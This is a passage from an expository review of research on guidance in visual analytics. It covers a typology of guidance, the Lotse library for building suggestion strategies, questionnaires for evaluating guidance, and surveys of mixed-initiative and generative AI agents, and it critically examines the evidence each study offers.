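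Pérez-Messina and colleagues divide the user's work into adding elements, exploring layouts and fine-tuning positions. They classify snapping as orienting guidance of the "pinpoint" kind, the panels as directing guidance and the automatic changes as prescribing guidance. (These labels follow the paper's detailed analysis; its first description of the two interfaces swaps the last two.) On this reading, the suggestive interface reduces exploration to browsing, and the adaptive one reduces it to a lookup. They say this explains why users were frustrated by their lack of agency even though they found the layouts good.

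The original experiments support part of this account. O'Donovan and colleagues had online workers make posters with one of the three versions, then asked other workers to choose between pairs of the posters. Posters from the adaptive interface received 63.4% of the votes against posters from the plain editor, and those from the suggestive interface received 57.7%. The second figure leaves out about a third of the suggestive-interface posters, because their makers accepted no suggestions.

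In separate tests, people tried the plain editor and either an adaptive or a suggestive version. The plain editor was preferred by 60% of those who compared it with the adaptive version and 59% of those who compared it with the suggestive one. Many said they liked having more control. One complained that the program resized things "without my permission", and another felt the suggestions were too good to leave room for a different design.

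Such comments fit the typology, but the numbers are weaker evidence. Forty people compared the plain and adaptive versions, so 60% is 24 people, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in four. The two versions also had nearly equal average ratings. If people objected to guidance because it took away their choices, they should have objected more to the adaptive interface, which leaves them fewer, but the two percentages are almost the same.

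The second case, ForceSPIRE, is a tool for exploring text documents that places similar ones close together (Endert, Fiaux and North, 2012, *Semantic Interaction for Visual Text Analytics*). When a user drags one document, related ones follow. When she drops it onto another that she has pinned in place, the program gives more weight to the keywords the two share and rearranges the other documents. In the typology's terms, the guide observes how she arranges documents and then uses the new layout to steer her exploration.

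Pérez-Messina and colleagues use this to explain why ForceSPIRE's users felt they were piecing information together and not steering a model. They cite the 2012 paper for that observation, but it comes from a separate test with six users. The only trial in the 2012 paper is a 70-minute session with one student, and Endert and colleagues write in the paper that a formal user study is still needed.

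In the third case, Topic-Tree, four people ranked the models an expert had refined above the automatic ones. The authors suggest that this preference for directing over prescribing guidance could be general. But the four people were judging finished results and had not worked under either kind of guidance.

### Users who learn to steer the guide

The authors also sort whole systems by how much guidance they provide and how much they learn from the user. Weak systems do little of either. Proactive systems, such as Topic-Tree, make many suggestions but learn little from the user. Passive systems, such as ForceSPIRE, learn a lot from the user but offer little guidance. Co-adaptive systems, such as DesignScape, do a lot of both.

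This is a looser use of "co-adaptive" than in the 2021 model. DesignScape responds to the current layout and to any elements the user has locked, but O'Donovan and colleagues do not describe it as learning the user's taste over time. Pérez-Messina and colleagues say that co-adaptive systems may or may not have an inference loop, the part of their model where adaptation happens. So a system can count as co-adaptive here without updating its model of the user.

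They predict that users of co-adaptive systems will discover they can tune the guidance by changing their own behaviour. If the software also has an inference loop, it could respond to that change, and each side might begin to act to get a certain reaction from the other, as players do in a game.

The first half of this prediction already had some support, since two of the experts who tested the topic-model agents chose some of their reactions to teach the agents. If users act partly to teach the software, their clicks are less reliable evidence of what they want at that moment. None of the three cases tests what would happen if the software were designed to allow for this.

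### How far the mapping holds

The table of perspective changes follows from definitions, and nobody measured what users were searching for before and after a suggestion. The cases don't provide that evidence, because the researchers already knew the results they were explaining. To test the table, researchers would need to predict, before an experiment, which version of a tool will turn exploring into browsing, and then look for signs of that change in users' behavior.

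Such a test would first require agreement on what the user was doing before the suggestion. The authors concede that two analysts may break the same system down differently, depending on how much detail they include and what they assume the user knows and intends. A list of three folders changes the historian's task if she was exploring the whole archive but not if she had already decided to read those folders, and a record of her clicks may look the same in both cases. They also admit that it is debatable whether guidance can be separated from the rest of a system, since any well-chosen colour scale could count as orienting guidance.

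Their later paper, *A Methodology for Task-Driven Guidance Design* (Pérez Messina, Ceneda and Miksch, 2023), turns the typology into a design procedure. Designers define the target of the analysis, identify the user's searches, describe matching guidance tasks, and specify which guidance to give and when. This could make descriptions more uniform, but the paper starts from the typology and doesn't test it.

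### Who the suggestion comes from

An experiment with 87 people suggests that the four questions leave something out. In *Guidance Source Matters*, Narechania, Endert and Sinha (2025) asked participants to choose between 5 and 15 of a data set's 33 attributes for a business report on what drives online sales. Four of the five groups could request up to ten suggestions, one attribute at a time. All four received suggestions from the same set, seven relevant and three irrelevant, in random order. These groups differed only in whether the suggestions were attributed to an AI model, a respected industry expert, a group of analysts in the participant's own organization, or no source. The fifth group got no suggestions.

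These are the medians for each group:

| Stated source | Attributes chosen | Minutes before first request | Regret about relying on suggestions (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 9 | 2.81 | 5 |
| Expert | 9 | 2.19 | 2 |
| Group of analysts | 7 | 0.28 | 2 |
| None given | 10.5 | 0.45 | 3.5 |
| No suggestions | 6 | – | – |

People who thought the suggestions came from AI regretted relying on them most, yet they also gave them the highest score for added value (5, against 3 for each human source). People chose more attributes when they got suggestions without a stated source than when they got none, a statistically significant difference. The number of attributes also differed significantly between people who were told the suggestions came from a group of analysts and those given each of the other two named sources.

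Narechania and colleagues also conclude that people verified AI suggestions more than human ones. After receiving a suggestion, participants in the AI condition interacted with the suggested attributes a median of 31 more times than before, compared with 14 for the expert and 12.5 for the group. But this measure totals interactions across all the suggestions a person received, and people typically requested five from the AI and three from either human source. Part of the gap may therefore reflect more suggestions rather than closer checking.

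Each condition had only 17 or 18 people, and most requested only some of the ten suggestions, so they did not all see the same mix of good and bad ones. Even so, people used the guidance differently across the four conditions, although the typology's four questions would have the same answers in each. To fill this gap, Narechania and colleagues propose a fifth question, "from whom".

Their data also bear on the claim that prescribing turns exploration into lookup. Pérez-Messina and colleagues define the degrees of guidance partly by the number of options, and a single suggestion counts as prescribing. Participants with access to suggestions looked at a median of 20 to 25 different attributes, depending on the source, compared with 16 for those without. Some of the extra attributes were probably the suggested ones, and the researchers did not test this difference for significance, but there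 is no sign that the suggestions cut exploration short. They appeared in a side panel next to the full list of attributes, and four people in each of the four conditions never asked for one. How much a suggestion constrains someone may depend more on how easy it is to ignore than on the number of options.

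## Lotse, a software library for building guidance

Collins, Andrienko and colleagues wrote in *Guidance in the human–machine analytics process* (2018) that systems for guiding data analysts "remain largely theoretical" and that the practical ones were mostly demonstrations. They knew of no practical analysis tool to which people gave as much control as drivers who follow car navigation turn by turn. They also found the theory too abstract, partly because it described analysts' tasks in terms such as "sense-making", which give a programmer little to build from.

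Four years later, in *Lotse* (2022), Sperrle, Ceneda and El-Assady made the same complaint about the framework that Collins and colleagues had proposed. They responded with a software library, ready-made code that programmers can build into their own tools. They named it Lotse, German for "guide", and presented it at the IEEE VIS conference that October.

### Suggestions first, needs later

In earlier models, the software infers what the analyst needs and then composes a suggestion to match. The first step is the harder one, because the same behavior can have different causes. For example, someone planning a holiday with a chart of the world's weather may keep switching between March and April because she is comparing the two months or because she has lost her place.

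With Lotse, designers instead start with suggestions they already know how to produce, such as pointing out unusual data points or proposing a different chart. They write a small strategy for each, with an initial rule for when it should apply. The system can revise that rule as users accept or reject its suggestions. The topic-model agents of 2021, each built around one repair, were a forerunner of this approach.

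The designer first fills in a strategy template, a form that sets out what the suggestion will contain, when it should appear, how much control it takes and whether it should adapt. The designer also specifies on the form whether the suggestion should support an analyst who is already on the right path, so that she moves faster, or correct her by trying to change what she is doing. Interrupting her is acceptable and even desirable when the aim is correction. Each template covers exactly one kind of suggestion, a limit that Sperrle and colleagues hoped would keep the work manageable for beginners.

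A programmer then turns the template into two short files. The strategy file defines the broad situations in which the suggestion is available. The action file contains the exact condition for making the suggestion, its content, and what happens when the user accepts or rejects it. Both files use YAML, a plain-text format for settings, with snippets of Python where a rule needs a calculation.

These rules use the analysis state, Lotse's record of the session. In the weather tool, this record includes the month on screen and the cities the user has pointed at. The tool has to send this information to Lotse, so a click has no effect on the guidance unless a programmer has made the tool report it.

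Several actions may produce suggestions at once. The meta-strategy selects which ones to show, for instance by favouring those that resemble the last suggestion or those that differ from it. In the weather tool, it gives suggestions about the current month priority over suggestions to leave that month.

Lotse runs all this in two timed loops, an inner and an outer one, which correspond loosely to the guidance loop and the inference loop of the 2022 typology. By default, the inner loop checks every second whether any active strategy has a suggestion and whether an earlier suggestion is out of date. It also restarts immediately when the analysis state changes. The outer loop checks every 30 seconds which strategies should be active. It only evaluates a yes-or-no rule for each strategy, so the developer would have to supply any prediction of what the analyst will do, such as the typology describes.

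### When to suggest another month

The authors' example strategy suggests moving on to the next month once the user has seen enough of the current one. It is active only while no other suggestion is open, and its action uses this condition:

cities inspected / all cities > threshold

The threshold starts at 0.10, and each rejection raises it by 0.05, up to a maximum of 0.90. If the chart shows 200 cities, the rule works out as follows:

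| Rejections so far | Threshold | Cities inspected before the next suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | More than 20 |
| 1 | 0.15 | More than 30 |
| 3 | 0.25 | More than 50 |
| 16 or more | 0.90 | More than 180 |

An acceptance moves the chart to the new month and rescales the threshold.

The example is easy to follow, but it also shows how much a simple rule assumes. The rule counts a city as inspected once the mouse pointer has hovered over it, so a sweep across a crowded corner of the chart could use up the first twenty cities in a few seconds. It also treats every rejection as an objection to when the suggestion appeared. A user who rejects April because she can travel only in March will get the same suggestion again later.

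Lotse runs the developer's code when a user accepts or rejects a suggestion, or starts or stops previewing one. That code may change a threshold, retrain a machine-learning model or do nothing. Lotse has no learning method of its own, so how well a system built with it adapts depends on the developer's code.

A second example adapts the content of suggestions. The user marks favourite cities and hides uninteresting ones, and the software suggests similar cities. Each acceptance or rejection changes the weights given to temperature, rainfall and the other weather measures when calculating similarity. Another strategy uses the same weights to suggest a month in which more cities resemble the favourites. Sperrle and colleagues present both examples as demonstrations of what designers could build, and report no trials with people planning a holiday.

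### Two teams with a week each

To find out whether others could use the library, the authors recruited four developers, who worked in two teams. Three were graduate students and one was a final-year master's student. All had experience building visual analytics systems, but none had built guidance into one. After an introduction of about an hour, each team had a week to add guidance to its own system. The authors answered questions during the week, helped one team find a syntax error, and interviewed both teams at the end.

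One team was developing iNNspector, a program for finding faults in neural networks. Users may not know which of its many diagnostic tools to try next, so the team wrote rules to recommend one. For example, if someone has recently looked at a network's running time, hasn't yet checked how much storage it needs and has been inactive for a while, the program suggests the storage tool. Users can learn from these suggestions, but the program doesn't adapt to their feedback, because the team already had typical sequences of tools in mind.

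The other team had just finished CorpusVis, a program for exploring collections of sheet music. The team wrote six strategies, including one to suggest removing duplicate pieces and another to suggest adding relevant ones. The strategies commonly keep a relevance score that rises when the user accepts a suggestion and falls when the user rejects one. If the score drops below a threshold, CorpusVis temporarily stops making that suggestion. The developers noticed that strategies "begin to compete with each other" as their number grows, and made some of them depend on whether the user had recently accepted or rejected suggestions from others.

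All six CorpusVis strategies prescribe a single step, although Collins and colleagues had advised that guidance should only ever suggest. This was because CorpusVis already used a pop-up tool to introduce new users to the program, and the team displayed its suggestions through the same tool, one at a time. The degree of guidance is a central design choice in the theory, but here it resulted from the software already in place.

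Both teams liked the library. The iNNspector developers called it "efficient" and "intuitive", and the CorpusVis developers said that writing one strategy gave them ideas for more. The iNNspector team also wanted Lotse to react to changes in selected parts of the analysis state and to let them add new strategies while the program was running. The CorpusVis team sometimes found it hard to work out why a suggestion appeared in the wrong situation, and asked for a gallery of examples to copy.

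The results on building guidance are encouraging. Two teams of beginners had working suggestions within a week, although no comparison team built the same thing without Lotse, and Lotse's developers were on hand to help. The studies did not test whether analysts worked better with the suggestions. Nobody reported how often CorpusVis users rejected a suggestion, or whether switching off unpopular strategies left them with more useful suggestions.

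### What Lotse leaves to the developer

Lotse can only choose suggestions using information that fits into the analysis state, which suits clicks, timings and mouse positions better than facial expressions or eye movements. It also needs a Python server, so it is harder to set up than a tool that runs entirely in the browser. Sperrle and colleagues designed it for beginners building fairly simple guidance and accept that it may be insufficient for very complex systems. They also want more evidence than they could get from four participants.

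Lotse cannot provide guidance for a system straight away, because it contains no trained models or ready-made general-purpose strategies. Some colleagues who saw early versions had expected it to do so for their own systems. A planned gallery was to offer strategies that developers could adapt.

The library is still available on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. Piwheels' *Lotse* page lists two releases, version 1.0.0 from March 2022 and version 1.0.1, dated April 2026. If the second date is right, someone was still maintaining Lotse four years later, though a change in only the last digit of a version number usually means a small fix.

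Sperrle and colleagues were also cautiously interested in letting software carry out some suggestions without asking, which is the automate phase of the 2021 model. In Lotse, each strategy could be automated separately, once it had reached its own learning goal. For example, CorpusVis might start removing duplicates automatically once a user had accepted that suggestion often enough, while still asking before it added new pieces. The CorpusVis developers wanted to explore the idea, and Sperrle and colleagues noted concerns about who would be in control. They did not set any learning goals, but a goal should be easier to set for removing duplicates than for a whole analysis.

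### Judging the result

Once developers can build guidance in a week, they need a way to tell whether it is any good. In 2023, Ceneda and colleagues, including Collins and El-Assady, published two questionnaires for this purpose, one with 18 items for experts and one with 27 for users. They had collected more than 180 terms from research on visualization and guidance, grouped them by similarity, and asked scholars in the field to comment on the result. Twenty-five replied. Some found the definitions of "adaptive" and "flexible" confusing and suggested swapping the two names. These are the final criteria:

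| Criterion | What good guidance does |
|---|---|
| Flexible | Varies the amount of help with the situation |
| Adaptive | Fits its content to the user's preferences, habits and task |
| Visible | Stands out clearly on the screen |
| Controllable | Lets the user switch it off, ask for alternatives or undo a step |
| Explainable | Makes clear what it suggests and why |
| Expressive | Presents suggestions in a form the user can act on |
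| Timely | Appears when the user needs it, and only then |
| Relevant | Helps the user towards the goal of the analysis |

The first trial used a weather tool much like Lotse's example. Five experts watched a video in which a hidden person supplied the suggestions and deliberately introduced faults. None of the suggestions came with an explanation, those in one scenario arrived late, and those in another were irrelevant to the task. The experts noticed the missing explanations and the irrelevant suggestions. Only one noticed the delay, and the tool scored well on timeliness.

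The tool's overall average was 5.1 out of 7, just above the method's sufficiency threshold of 5, so it passed despite having three deliberate faults. The scores for individual criteria are more useful than the overall average. Timing seems hard to judge from a video.

In the second trial, 39 students explored a data set on collisions between animals and aircraft with Voyager, a program that recommends charts. They trusted its recommendations and found them appropriate to the task, but gave it low marks for adapting to them. Three experts who assessed Voyager separately rated its adaptivity higher, and only one recognized that its suggestions don't depend on a user's preferences or past actions. This is the paper's most interesting result for co-adaptation, because it suggests that even specialists can fail to notice that a system isn't learning.

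Ceneda and colleagues also calculated Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely the answers to different items move together. It came to 0.87, which they took as evidence that the questionnaire is reliable and the criteria are not redundant. The first conclusion is reasonable, but the second does not follow, because items that overlap heavily also produce a high alpha. The students' questionnaire would still suit CorpusVis. Its developers could give it to two groups of users, with the relevance scores switched on for only one, and see whether the marks for "adaptive" and "relevant" differ.

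Comparisons of that kind are rare in the field. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance*, by Shayan Monadjemi and colleagues, examined 36 systems whose developers described them as mixed-initiative. Only eight of the papers compared a person and software working together with either one working alone. The most common evaluation was an interview, which can reveal whether people like a system but not whether it improves their work. In 2024, two years after Lotse, Sperrle and colleagues wrote that the effects of timing, adaptation and misleading suggestions often remained under-investigated.

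### When a language model writes the suggestions

Monadjemi and colleagues suggest that Lotse could turn common kinds of guidance into reusable parts, which researchers could test against each other. They also argue that large general-purpose AI models have removed much of the need to train a separate model for each task. About half of the systems they reviewed offer a few options and leave the choice to the user. They attribute this partly to a preference for human control and partly to a lack of capable software, and they expect more automation as the software improves.

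That would also change what researchers have to prove. In 16 of the 36 papers, researchers justified sharing the work by saying it was faster than a person working alone, but none claimed it was faster than automation alone. Monadjemi and colleagues think that developers will increasingly need to show what the person adds. This could be difficult for a task with a measurable answer, but a task such as choosing a holiday depends on the user's own preferences, so only the user can set the standard.

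*A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (Stähle, Jansen op de Haar et al., 2025), a wider survey with El-Assady as senior author, gives a similar picture of what the software does. It classifies 207 agents in 90 systems, counting the human users as agents too. Most of the software agents act only when something outside them triggers them, and few adapt. Only two agents signal whether they are available or busy, and no system lets its human users do so. A "not now" button would be easy to build with Lotse, and it would let users decline an interruption without teaching the software that the suggestion was bad.

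Stähle and colleagues found just one system in which software agents compete, the topic-model agents of 2021. They recommend trying this more often, because competing agents might offer a wider range of suggestions. This may take extra work, since the CorpusVis developers had to write additional rules to keep six strategies from interfering with each other.

In 2024 and 2025, about 40% of the models in newly published software agents were generative AI. In the systems Stähle and colleagues reviewed, these agents mostly produce or summarize material on request. They rarely take the initiative, and they retain little between requests because many rely on single calls to a language model. Such an agent may write an excellent suggestion but repeat it after the user rejects it. The survey's literature search dates from July 2025, so it does not cover the more capable agents released since.

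Language models also weaken one of the reasons for Lotse's design. Sperrle and colleagues started from ready-made suggestions because software was poor at inferring what users want, but as Stähle and colleagues point out, users can state their goal directly in a prompt. For example, someone could type "warm and dry in October, no long flights". But guidance is also for people who do not yet know what they are looking for and so cannot write such a prompt. A language model could supply a Lotse strategy with many plausible suggestions for them, but the developer would still have to decide when to show one and what to learn from a refusal.
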